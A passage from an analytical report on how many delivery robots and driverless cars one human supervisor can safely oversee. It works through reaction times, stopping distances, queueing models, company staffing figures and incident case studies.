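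Drivers with better situation awareness respond sooner to a takeover request. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a motorway simulator. The car gave three beeps and a text warning seven seconds before it would have hit a crash ahead. The difference in reaction time was greatest in drivers' first, reflexive response. Once they had taken over, the quality of their driving depended more on their spare mental capacity. Every request came within a minute of the session starting, so this experiment also provides little evidence about people who have been waiting for hours.

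A driver asked to take over can reach for the wheel faster than they can work out what is going on. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a study published by the British government, cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds. Drivers perceive the basics quickly but take longer to interpret road signs or predict how events will affect the road ahead.

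Lu (2016) showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road. They watched on a monitor, much as a remote supervisor would when opening an unfamiliar feed. According to Mutzenich and colleagues, the participants needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the layout of the traffic, and at least 20 seconds to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own.

The table separates these results from the few for people who were actually remote. The figures for tablet users and remote supervisors also come from studies that Mutzenich and colleagues review.

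| Who | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in a car | Take over | 2.72 seconds on average |
| Drivers in a car who were using a tablet | Take over | 5 to 8 seconds |
| People watching clips on a monitor | Reproduce the traffic layout | 7 to 20 seconds |
| Remote supervisors whose robot reported a failed plan | Gain situation awareness | About 29 seconds |
| Remote supervisors whose robot could not name the problem | Gain situation awareness | 162 seconds on average |

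The remote figures come from field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. They are not directly comparable with takeover times, because understanding a scene is a bigger task than taking hold of a steering wheel. But there are good reasons to expect remote supervisors to be slower. A driver who has been using a tablet still has some sense of the car's speed, the weather and the traffic, while a person who opens a video feed after an alert has none. Video also gives weaker depth cues, and control-room noise competes with any sound from the scene. However, a remote supervisor may have sensor data and camera angles that no driver has.

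All these times assume that the supervisor is free to answer and not already busy with another robot.

### How far the robot travels meanwhile

A short calculation turns the delays into distances:

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here d is the distance the robot covers before it stops, v is its speed when the danger appears, t is the time from then until the brakes engage, and a is its deceleration under braking. The first term, v × t, is the distance the robot covers before it starts to slow, and the second is its braking distance.

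The example uses 3 miles per hour (1.34 metres per second), which is San Francisco's limit for robots under test, and 13 miles per hour (5.81 metres per second), which is the top speed of Coco's new model on streets and bike lanes. The other inputs are assumptions, apart from one measured latency:

- The brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. This is a guess at a moderate stop, not a measurement from a sidewalk robot.
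- An attentive person takes 1.0 second to react.
- Latency adds 0.3 seconds, or 0.5 seconds if the average measured in the 5G field tests applies.
- A supervisor who was not following the scene needs 10 more seconds to look and understand. This is near the lower end of the range for the people who watched traffic clips.

At the higher speed, with an attentive remote supervisor and 0.3 seconds of latency, the robot travels 7.6 metres before braking and 8.4 metres while braking, or about 16 metres in total (5.81 × 1.3 + 5.81² ÷ 4).

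| Who stops the robot | t | At 3 mph | At 13 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person nearby with a stop control | 1.0 s | 1.8 m | 14.3 m |
| Attentive remote supervisor, assumed latency | 1.3 s | 2.2 m | 16.0 m |
| Attentive remote supervisor, measured latency | 1.5 s | 2.5 m | 17.2 m |
| Remote supervisor who needs 10 more seconds, assumed latency | 11.3 s | 15.6 m | 74.1 m |
| Remote supervisor who needs 10 more seconds, measured latency | 11.5 s | 15.9 m | 75.3 m |

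Inattention adds far more to a robot's stopping distance than latency does. At 13 miles per hour, the measured latency adds 2.9 metres, while the 10 extra seconds from inattention add 58 metres. Keeping supervisors watching would therefore shorten the distance more than a perfect network would. Better brakes would not make up for inattention either, because the robot would travel 67 metres in the 11.5 seconds before they engaged.

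Being nearby helps only if the person is paying attention. If someone beside the robot's route with a stop control also lost 10 seconds, the robot would travel about 72 metres at 13 miles per hour, only slightly less than with a remote supervisor. A shout might rouse the nearby person sooner, though.

At low speed, small differences can still matter. If a child steps out two metres ahead of a robot travelling at 3 miles per hour, an attentive person nearby can just stop it in time, but an attentive remote supervisor cannot. At 13 miles per hour, the braking distance alone is 8.4 metres, so neither a person nor the robot's own software could stop it in time.

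The 10-second figure may be too high for a well-trained supervisor, who can order a stop before understanding the scene. Suppose a company tells its supervisors to stop the robot first and look afterwards, and they respond as quickly as the average car driver. With the measured latency, t falls to about 3.2 seconds and the distance at 13 miles per hour falls to about 27 metres. Stopping first is a sensible rule, although a robot that stops in the middle of a crossing creates a new danger. The rule also depends on the supervisor receiving an alert or looking at the right moment.

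### Problems that can wait

If a robot has already stopped, v and d are both zero, however long the supervisor takes. Remote help is therefore well suited to a robot that has stopped in a safe place and needs a decision.

People are good at many of these decisions. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a crowd in the road. A human driver might edge forward through people who were in the way, but would not do so if they had gathered around an injured person. Software may not recognise the difference, but a supervisor who watches the video for half a minute probably will. Similar judgements arise when a police officer waves a robot on.

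How much time a supervisor has to act depends on where the robot has stopped. If the supervisor needs 162 seconds to understand why it stopped, the delay is a nuisance on a wide sidewalk but a serious hazard on a crossing.

Colley and colleagues cite other researchers who warn that requiring a remote person to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds would be unsafe. Those researchers would allow remote takeovers only when the vehicle has pulled over or is travelling at less than 10 miles per hour. That speed limit is reasonable for a person who already knows the scene. But under the assumptions above, a robot at 10 miles per hour would travel 56 metres if its supervisor needed 10 more seconds.

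Farm machines involve both kinds of problem. A clogged cultivator behind a driverless tractor harms nobody, but at 3.1 miles per hour the tractor would drag it for about 225 metres while a supervisor spent 162 seconds working out what was wrong. If the tractor stopped automatically when the load on the implement changed, the farm would lose only working time. The half-hourly video checks in the Monarch trial could have caught a clog, but the tractor might have spoiled up to 2.5 kilometres of rows first. The checks could not have protected a worker who knelt in front of the tractor between them.

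In a middle category of cases, the supervisor sees trouble coming half a minute ahead. Someone who knows the neighbourhood might notice children leaving a school at the end of the street and slow the robot down or reroute it. This may be the most valuable thing a remote supervisor can do for a moving robot, but it depends on continuous watching, which is the part of the job that people do worst.

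### Would better alerts and screens close the gap?

Designers can reply that nobody has to watch an uneventful video feed if the robot reliably calls for help, and that a good screen helps the supervisor understand the scene faster. Several experiments support them. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), an interface that drivers could feel as well as see reduced their average takeover time from about 8 seconds to 4.4. A robot moving at 13 miles per hour travels about 21 metres in the 3.6 seconds saved.

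The way supervisors give help also affects how many requests they can resolve. Colley and colleagues found that participants resolved the fewest when they had to draw the car's path with a mouse. Drawing a path through the road works took at least ten inputs per car, even without changing the zoom. Choosing among paths that the system offered took only three, and participants preferred it. The simulation did not include latency, which might make drawing even harder.

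An alert that names the problem seems to save even more time. Supervisors whose robots reported a failed plan understood the situation more than two minutes sooner than those whose robots could not give a reason. Some of this difference may arise because robots can probably name easy problems more often than hard ones.

Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that people understood driving videos less well when they also had a rear-view feed. Participants in the truck trial had asked for a view all round the vehicle, so supervisors may want views that don't help them. Mutzenich also found that people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree videos in a headset instead of on a screen. But a headset may be hard to wear for a full shift, and wearing one makes it difficult to glance at another robot.

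None of these improvements helps if the robot's software misinterprets the scene and sends an alert too late or not at all. In Tempe, an alert sent when the system recognised the coming collision would have left the driver 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time. The vest in the experiment by Wang and colleagues has the same limitation. The simulation supplied the location of every hazard, but a real vest would give no warning if the robot's sensors missed a cyclist.

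Designers could make the software alert the supervisor earlier, whenever it can't reliably identify what its sensors detect. That would have given the Tempe driver several more seconds, but it would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a robot meets one real danger in every 1,000 hours and raises one false alarm an hour. Only about one alert in 1,000 would matter. A supervisor would soon learn to dismiss alerts without much thought, and would again be likely to miss the rare real danger.

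When a collision is seconds away, the robot should brake automatically rather than rely on a better alert, because a supervisor needs several seconds to understand the scene. If the software has enough evidence to call a supervisor, it has enough to brake. A needless stop by a slow delivery robot does little harm on most sidewalks, so its designers can let it brake on weak evidence and have the supervisor decide afterwards whether it should go on. A car on a fast road cannot brake as readily, because the driver behind may run into it.

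## How many robots can one person supervise?

A robot that brakes by itself and waits for a decision leaves its supervisor free to help other robots, so one person can supervise more robots when each needs help less often. The limit depends on how long each call for help takes, how long a stopped robot can safely wait, and how often several robots call at once.

### Fan-out

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate the largest number of robots one person can manage. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person spends on the robot each time it needs attention. They called the resulting number of robots the fan-out:

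fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is NT ÷ IT + 1, where neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run unattended and interaction time (IT) is how long each call takes. While one robot runs unattended, the person can serve NT ÷ IT others, and adding 1 counts the first robot. If each robot runs for 30 minutes between calls and each call takes one minute, fan-out is 30 ÷ 1 + 1, or 31 robots. Remote driving has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one, which is also Germany's legal limit for remote drivers.

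Thirty-one is an optimistic figure, because it requires the robots to call one after another, as if they had appointments. If two robots call in the same minute, one of them has to wait. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, and her co-authors later added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time (WT) includes the time a robot spends queuing behind others and the time before the supervisor notices that it needs help. An average wait of one minute reduces fan-out from 31 to 16, and an average wait of four minutes reduces it to 7. The wait depends on how many robots share the supervisor, so the formula needs a model of the queue to supply WT.

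A company will also underestimate interaction time if it counts only the minute its supervisors spend giving instructions. Supervisors first need to understand the scene, which took 162 seconds in the field trials that Mutzenich and colleagues reviewed. Including this brings interaction time to 3.7 minutes, so fan-out is about 9 even with no waiting.

### How the wait grows

The simplest model of the queue has one supervisor who answers calls in the order they arrive. It assumes that:

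- robots call at random and independently of each other
- calls last one minute on average, but some are much longer than others
- the supervisor never takes a break or gets slower
- the flow of new calls stays the same however many robots are already waiting.

If N robots each call every 30 minutes, the supervisor is busy for a share ρ = N ÷ 30 of the time, and the mean wait for an answer is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) minutes. At 15 robots, the supervisor is busy half the time and the mean wait is one minute. The wait rises from four minutes at 24 robots to nine at 27, because a supervisor who is busy 90 percent of the time has few gaps in which to clear a backlog.

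The last assumption makes these figures too high for a small fleet. A robot that is waiting for help cannot call again, so calls come less often as the queue grows. The right-hand column of the table accounts for this. There, each robot is assumed to run for an average of 30 minutes after the supervisor finishes helping it before it calls again.

| Robots | Supervisor busy, simple queue | Mean wait, simple queue | Mean wait, finite fleet |
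|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 minute | 0.7 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 4 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 31 | More calls than time | Grows without limit | 4.0 minutes |

The finite fleet has shorter queues partly because many of its robots are stopped. With 31 robots, the number that fan-out allows, an average of 4.4, or about one in seven, are waiting for help or receiving it at any moment. A company might accept this on wide sidewalks, where the delays mostly make food arrive cold, but not if its robots tend to stop on crossings.

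Averages also don't show the longest waits, which matter most for safety. In the simple queue, about 4 percent of calls wait more than five minutes when one supervisor has 15 robots, and about 29 percent do with 24 robots. Answering robots on crossings before robots on sidewalks would help the most urgent cases if the software knows where each robot has stopped and the supervisor can interrupt a less urgent call.

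All these figures are for a supervisor who is on call. Someone who spends 80 percent of the time dealing with one robot after another has little time to watch the robots that are still moving. A company that assigns 24 such robots to one person has therefore given up most continuous monitoring, even if all 24 video feeds are on the screen.

Supervisors can shorten the wait by sharing their robots. If two people each have 24 robots, the mean wait in the simple queue is four minutes. If they share all 48 and whoever is free takes the next call, it falls to about 1.8 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. But sharing makes it less likely that the person who answers knows the street or has dealt with that robot before. If this unfamiliarity added just six seconds to each call, the mean wait would rise to 3.8 minutes, almost as long as without sharing, because supervisors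 who are busy most of the time have very little room for slower calls.

### Calls that come together

Robots in the same city do not call for help independently, because the same storm or power cut affects many of them. Heavy rain can flood several curb ramps on different routes within an hour. A power cut darkens traffic signals, and robots that run the same software are likely to have the same difficulty at each one. A mobile network failure is worse, because the robots stop and cannot call at all. When the connection returns, all their alerts may arrive within seconds.

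If all 24 robots assigned to one supervisor call at the same moment, and each call takes a minute, the average robot waits 11.5 minutes and the last one waits 23. Two supervisors sharing 48 robots would take just as long to reach the last one if all 48 called together, because neither would have spare time to help the other.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm the decision before they crossed. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests had come so close together that they created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service in the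 city that evening.

Waymo said it introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. This was reasonable when a few cars occasionally met a broken signal, but in a large fleet it left cars blocking the road while they waited for confirmation of a choice their software had usually made correctly. Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with fewer checks.

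In February 2026, Waymo told US senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, though some will have been charging or parked. If each call took one minute, 70 people could keep up only if each car called less than once every 43 minutes on average. That may be easy on an ordinary day, but during a power cut a taxi could meet several traffic lights that are out on a single trip and call for help at each one.

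One remedy is to let a supervisor answer a question once for the whole fleet, for example by telling every robot to treat dark signals in a certain district as stop signs. This could clear hundreds of identical calls in a minute, but a mistaken answer would also apply to hundreds of robots, some of which might be at junctions where it was dangerous. Calling the robots back before a forecast storm is safer, but no one can do that before an unexpected power cut.

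Sometimes several robots need help because of where they are. The Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robots have his old job* describes a period when people pushed over almost every Serve robot that crossed the corner of Sunset Boulevard and La Brea Avenue. A remote supervisor cannot put a robot back on its wheels, so Serve stationed staff nearby to do it. Its field staff also collect robots that have ended up in areas with a poor network connection. A company that counts only its remote supervisors will therefore underestimate how many people it needs when something goes wrong in one neighbourhood.

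### One supervisor and four robots underground

The best account of a supervisor with too many robots to handle comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground urban structures to find objects such as backpacks and mannequins. Only one member of each team, the human supervisor, could interact with the robots during a run. At the final in September 2021, the winning team, CERBERUS, had 60 minutes to find as many of 40 objects as possible.

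*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the supervisor managed four walking robots. He sent each one to explore for 5 to 13 minutes before it returned to radio range. The return could take as long as the outward journey, so a robot could be away for 10 to 26 minutes. If each new instruction had taken the supervisor two minutes, fan-out would have been 6 to 14 robots.

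Four robots still overloaded him, because besides giving them instructions, he had to check each object they reported before submitting it for a point. The team had set the robots' gas sensors to report carbon dioxide at 1,500 parts per million, half the official threshold, hoping to detect leaks from further away. Between the 10th and 15th minutes, one robot sent 30 gas reports, which went into a queue that he had to work through in order of arrival. He scored no points from the 15th minute to the 33rd.

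Tranzatto and colleagues do not describe a wrong decision by the supervisor, so it would be misleading to call this supervisor error. The team chose a sensitive threshold before the run and relied on him to deal with the extra reports. A delivery company does much the same when it sets its robots to call for help whenever they are slightly unsure. Fan-out would not reflect this extra work unless the company counted the time spent on every alert, including false alarms and repeats.

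Switching between robots also took time, because the supervisor had to request the new robot's map and sensor data and wait for them to arrive over a shared wireless link, which could take several seconds. He also used separate interfaces for controlling robots and checking reports, and Tranzatto and colleagues thought that combining them would have reduced the load. In the last seven minutes he stopped sending the robots to new places and only worked through the reports he already had.

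The four robots were operational for about half of their combined time on the course. They presumably spent some of the rest waiting for the supervisor, although robots also stop for technical reasons. The team still won. The supervisor corrected two reports in which a robot had found an object but misidentified it, and he spotted another object himself in the images from a robot's camera.

*CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single robot could take all of the supervisor's attention in earlier rounds of the competition, in 2019 and 2020. He had to drive a wheeled rover remotely, and the optical cable it trailed could tangle in its wheels. Moving a walking robot to a new area also took his full attention, because he had to lay out a series of waypoints. By the final, he could give a walking robot a single destination and let it find its own way. This kind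 of improvement raises fan-out because the instruction takes less time and the robot can then be left alone for longer.

Supervising robots in the tunnels was in some ways easier than supervising delivery robots, because there were no pedestrians, the shift lasted an hour, and the supervisor was an expert who had helped prepare for the event. But the tunnels were unfamiliar and communication was often poor. This is only one team's experience, but it shows that a number of robots that seems manageable in theory can overload a supervisor.

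### Experiments with several robots

Two experiments tested what happens when several robots need help from the same person at once. In their road-works simulation, Colley and colleagues varied the number of cars that requested help simultaneously from one to four. Participants had 120 seconds to resolve all the requests in a trial, so four requests left an average of 30 seconds per car.

Colley and colleagues concluded that people can handle several requests at once "with degraded performance". Their system could present up to seven, but they stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four were already highly demanding. Simultaneous requests like these are more typical of a power cut than of an ordinary shift. The result suggests that people cope with a burst of requests by doing each task less well, whereas in the queueing model they work at a steady pace and the other requests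 wait. Whether delay or poorer work is worse depends on the robot. A stationary robot can wait, but a hurried supervisor may send it the wrong way.

Colley and colleagues also cite a team that asked how many extra people a control room needs when one vehicle takes up a supervisor's full attention. The supervisor's other vehicles are then unsupervised until someone else takes over. Colley and colleagues describe a proposed control room that deals with this by dividing the work among a coordinator who tracks all incidents, staff who drive individual vehicles remotely, and others who look after the fleet. The robot-to-person ratio for such a room should count everyone on duty, since a person who looks after 20 robots may depend on two colleagues who are ready to drive them.

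When several robots call for help at the same time, somebody also has to decide which to help first. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tested software that makes this choice. Their robots were video game characters that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The software recorded which robot a person chose to control when there were only a few, then used those choices to pick a robot for the person when there were many.

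The method gives each robot i a score, φ, based on its current state, sᵢ. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing that robot is

P(i) = e^φ(sᵢ) ÷ the sum of e^φ(sⱼ) over all robots j

A robot's chance of getting help depends on how its score compares with the other robots' scores. In a user study, 12 people each managed 12 robots with and without this assistance, and did significantly better with it.

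Swamy and colleagues also ran a test in which a computer program stood in for the person, so they knew which robot it would have preferred. Software trained on fleets of four robots picked the preferred robot out of 12 in 79 percent of cases. A simpler method, based on whether the person had intervened with each robot considered separately, was right in 32 percent. It treated every robot the person had passed over as not needing help, when the person may have been busy with a robot in more trouble.

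A company can easily make the same mistake with its own records. If a supervisor never opened a robot's alert, the log may show no intervention even though the robot needed one. If the company estimated its staffing needs from interventions alone, the robots assigned to its busiest supervisors would seem to need the least help.

Software that ranks alerts could help a supervisor when one robot stops at a fence and another stops in the middle of a road at the same moment. But if the software learns from people's choices, its judgement can at best match theirs. If supervisors habitually prioritise the robot whose order is most overdue, the software will too. Like any alert, it also fails if the robot misreads the scene. The participants were playing a video game, where nobody gets hurt, so they may have been more willing to accept the software's choice.

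### What companies disclose

Data from real fleets would be more useful than simulations, but it is scarce. The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that companies are "reluctant to share their human-to-robot ratios". Companies that do give figures may count different things, such as how many robots one person watches at a time, how many are assigned to each person, or how many staff the whole fleet has.

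The same staffing gives different ratios depending on whether one counts all employees or only those on duty. In 2018, Starship had 100 remote staff and 127 robots, or 1.3 robots per employee, but those employees did not all work at once. If the robots ran for 84 hours a week and each employee worked 40, about 48 people would have been on duty at a time, or one for every 2.7 robots.

The table lists what companies and authorities have stated, including some figures that people could mistake for supervision ratios or assistance rates.

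| Fleet | Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | 2018 | 100 people, 127 robots | Staff employed, not staff on duty | MIT Technology Review and Realtid |
| Starship | January 2018 | Half of road crossings without help | Crossings, not deliveries | MIT Technology Review |
| GUSS orchard sprayers | 2019 | Up to 10 per supervisor | Robots watched | Kernazitskas |
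| Eiheiji, Japan | March 2021 | Up to 3 per supervisor | Legal maximum | SIP-adus |
| Driverless taxis, China | December 2023 | At least 1 person per 3 cars | Minimum staffing in official guidelines | China's transport ministry |
| Serve | Early 2024 | Up to 4 moving robots per supervisor | Robots watched | Serve's annual report for 2023 |
| Serve | January 2024 | Fewer than 1 delivery in 500 | Deliveries that needed physical help | Serve's prospectus |
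| Waymo | February 2026 | About 70 people, 3,000 cars | Staff on duty and the whole fleet | Waymo's letter to Markey |

The Japanese and Chinese figures are limits set by the authorities, so they do not show how many vehicles each person supervises in practice. The Los Angeles Times reports that Coco wants 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, about seven times as many as it had in February. Coco used to rely on remote drivers and could hardly hire them at the same rate, so its plan depends on robots that need much less help.

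Serve's ratio of four robots per supervisor comes from the annual report it filed on 29 February 2024 (Serve Robotics, *Prospectus Supplement No. 1*, 2024), when it had just over 100 robots. About 25 supervisors could have watched them all. Serve Robotics (2026) reported deploying its 2,000th robot in mid-December 2025. At the old ratio, a fleet of that size would need 500 supervisors on duty if every robot was moving. The ratio has probably risen since, but an outsider cannot tell by how much from the size of the fleet.

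A large fleet also needs a lot of physical help. If 2,000 robots each made 20 deliveries a day, and one delivery in 500 needed someone to go out to the robot, field staff would have 80 such jobs a day. Serve's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that these jobs "scale with the robots". Remote supervision might grow more slowly than the fleet, but the work of rescuing fallen robots probably cannot unless they fall less often.

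### An assistance rate that came from a misreading

One published figure suggests that Serve's robots need help on most of their deliveries. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation that tests whether navigation software could make a delivery robot profitable. Its cost inputs include a remote assistance rate of 80 percent, which the paper describes as the proportion of deliveries that require a remote operator to intervene. The paper cites Serve Robotics' *Prospectus* (2024), issued for the company's public share offering in April of that year.

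In the prospectus passage that Kim and colleagues reproduce, Serve estimates that its robots can "navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously". The researchers appear to have mistaken the share of the environment that robots can handle alone for the share of deliveries that need help.

Subtracting 80 from 100 also doesn't give the share of deliveries that needed help in 2024. If the difficult fifth of the environment is concentrated in a few streets that most robots avoid, far fewer than 20 percent of deliveries may have needed help. If it consists of road crossings, where the prospectus says supervisors assist, nearly every delivery might have included one.

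The error does not seem to affect the main results of *CostNav*. Kim and colleagues list a supervisor's wage and Serve's ratio of four robots per supervisor among their inputs, but the operating costs they report include only electricity, repairs, refunds, injuries and property damage. None of the seven navigation methods they tested made money, even with the supervisor's wage left out. But a staffing estimate based on the 80 percent figure would have no basis in Serve's data.

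A more informative comparison in *CostNav* is how often robots needed physical rescue. The navigation method that completed the most deliveries on time needed it in 20 percent of simulated runs, which averaged only about 90 metres, and in two of eight runs on a real robot. Serve reported fewer than one in 500. The robots in *CostNav* had no remote supervisor, so some of the gap may be due to trouble that Serve's supervisors prevent. Nobody can say how much, because Serve also has different software and can choose its routes.

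### Why companies want higher ratios

Kim and colleagues collected cost figures that show why companies want each supervisor to handle more robots. They used a supervisor wage of $24 an hour, an average delivery time of 22 minutes and a customer delivery fee of $3.49. With one supervisor per robot, supervision would cost $8.80 per delivery, not counting the time between orders or any other expense. At Serve's ratio of four robots per supervisor, it would cost $2.20.

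Serve's prospectus suggests that its robots could eventually bring the average cost of a delivery below $1. With these inputs, supervision alone would cost $1 or more per delivery unless each person supervised at least nine robots. A legal limit of three, like the one at Eiheiji, would therefore make the target impossible to meet as long as supervisors earned ordinary wages.

As the ratio rises, each additional robot saves less and adds more to the wait. Raising the ratio from one robot to four saves $6.60 per delivery, and raising it from four to 15 saves another $1.61. Going from 15 to 27 saves only 26 cents. In the queueing example, that last step increases the mean wait from one minute to nine, or from 0.7 minutes to 2.6 if the model accounts for the fleet's limited size. A company with 27 robots per supervisor would also have almost no spare capacity when a storm or a power cut made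 many of them call for help at once. Saving 26 cents per delivery does not seem to justify these drawbacks in any city where robots stop on crossings, but the company receives the saving while other people on the road bear much of the burden.

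## What do incidents and field records show?

Thousands of delivery robots have worked on public streets, and some have gone wrong. The evidence consists mainly of passers-by's videos, company statements, a police report and the preliminary findings of a federal investigation. Seven cases have enough detail to ask five questions of each: was a human watching, could that person see the danger, was there time to act, did the person prevent or cause the harm, and would someone within sight of the robot have done better? In three cases, a supervisor's decision caused the problem. In most of the other four, it is unclear what the supervisor was doing.

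### Wrong decisions with time to spare

In 2022, a supervisor drove a Serve robot that had just finished a delivery through a police scene near Hollywood High School in Los Angeles, where a shooting had been reported. According to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022), the supervisor had taken over and paused at the police tape, then drove on after bystanders lifted it and apparently waved the robot through. Serve's procedure in such cases was to find another route. Under its policy, supervisors monitored and assisted robots at every intersection, and took control if a robot could not get round an obstacle within 30 seconds. In a statement carried by Gizmodo, Serve said the supervisor "believed they were being waved through" and called the incident human error.

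The supervisor could see the tape and could have waited. The video probably did not show whether the people lifting the tape had the authority to do so, whereas someone standing on the corner could have asked a police officer. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, concluded that "people make a lot of mistakes" and that the company needed to rely more on AI. He said the robot would never have crossed the tape by itself, but it still needed somebody to decide where to go. He also suggested software that recognises police officers and reminds the supervisor of local laws, which would do more to supply the missing information.

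A remote assistant for a driverless car made a similar mistake in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

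The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary account does not describe what the assistant saw. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have answered too quickly. The car was already stationary, so there was no need to hurry. If the assistant had ignored the question, the car would presumably have stayed where it was and caused less harm.

Someone on the sidewalk could easily have seen the bus's lights and stop arms. But a clear view does not guarantee the right decision, since five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus. Four of them passed before the assistant replied, and if the assistant saw them on the video, they may have made it look as if the bus was not signalling.

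On 24 March 2026, a Coco robot smashed the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. Carl Hansen, the company's head of government relations, said that dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and that a supervisor had decided to drive the robot through the shelter to avoid one of its posts. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Coco has since told its supervisors never to take a robot through a bus shelter, even if the way looks clear. The robot was slow, so the supervisor probably had time to choose a better route. Someone at the scene would have had a better chance of noticing the glass.

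These cases show that remote help can fail even when a decision can wait, which is when it should work best. Extra time helps only if the supervisor can use it to learn something. In Hollywood, the supervisor could not have learned who was allowed to lift the tape by watching it for longer. A wrong answer can also undo a safe stop, as it did in Austin, where the car had stopped correctly before the assistant told it there was no reason to.

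A supervisor was also in control of a Serve robot when a Waymo car hit it in West Hollywood on 27 December 2024. The robot had crossed the street, reached the curb, backed up a little and started towards the ramp as the car turned right. The car braked hard and hit the robot at 4 miles per hour, damaging neither vehicle, according to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024). The person who posted a video of the collision said the robot had run a red light, but the footage is inconclusive. It is therefore unclear whether the supervisor made a mistake or could even see the car on screen.

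### When the robot makes the mistake

The best record of an injury by a sidewalk robot is a university police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023). On 22 September 2023, a Starship robot at Arizona State University reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant and knocked her down. She had waited for the robot to pass before stepping behind it. The report describes a fresh cut about four inches long near her elbow, pain in her lower back and difficulty walking.

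Security cameras had recorded the robot reversing shortly before, when a car was trying to enter the parking garage. Starship designs its robots to back away from approaching cars at crossings. But the officer who watched the footage saw no car or other obstacle in front of the robot when it hit the attendant. The robot then moved forward a few feet and reversed towards her again as she lay on the ground. It stopped before reaching her, either by itself or because someone told it to.

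The police report does not mention a supervisor. Even an attentive remote supervisor could hardly have prevented the first impact. If the robot was a metre from the attendant and reversed at a metre per second, it hit her after one second, and the supervisor would have needed about 1.3 seconds to engage the brakes. There was more time before the second approach, which a remote supervisor or a person nearby with a stop control might have prevented. The person nearby probably could not have prevented the first impact either.

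The attendant later sued Starship and an unnamed remote supervisor. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), her complaint alleges that the supervisor either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards into her. The police evidence does not show which allegation, if either, is true.

Another collision involved a robot's fail-safe stop. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve robot repeatedly swerved into his path. He accelerated to get round it, the robot stopped dead, and he ran into it. Serve told the Los Angeles Times that software meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead made the robot impede him. The robot then sensed a person nearby and made a full stop, "which is considered its fail-safe state", according to Disability Scoop's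 *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). Chaney also says that the robot backed into him after the collision (ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter*, 2025), but Serve's statement mentions only the stop.

Chaney had time to take out his phone and film the robot, so a supervisor watching the right feed could probably have parked it at the edge of the sidewalk before he tried to pass. It is unclear whether anyone was watching. The robot's software was behaving as though the robot was giving way, so there was no reason for it to send an alert. A person walking with the robot could have pulled it aside or told Chaney which way it was going.

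Two days before the Coco crash in Chicago, a Serve robot went through the glass of another bus shelter. Security footage shows it rolling straight into the side panel, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Kashani said that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass was difficult to see in the robot's own video. A supervisor watching that video might have missed it too. Remote supervision in general has this weakness because the supervisor and the software depend on much of the same equipment. Someone on the sidewalk has a separate view and so offers a more independent check.

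The same problem may have arisen in Tallinn, Estonia, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026. A Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. Standing passengers fell, and the bus company said that up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the number as nine. Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals for pedestrians and vehicles. It is unclear whether a supervisor was watching. The same conditions could also confuse a person looking at a screen, though a supervisor who saw the bus coming might still have held the robot back.

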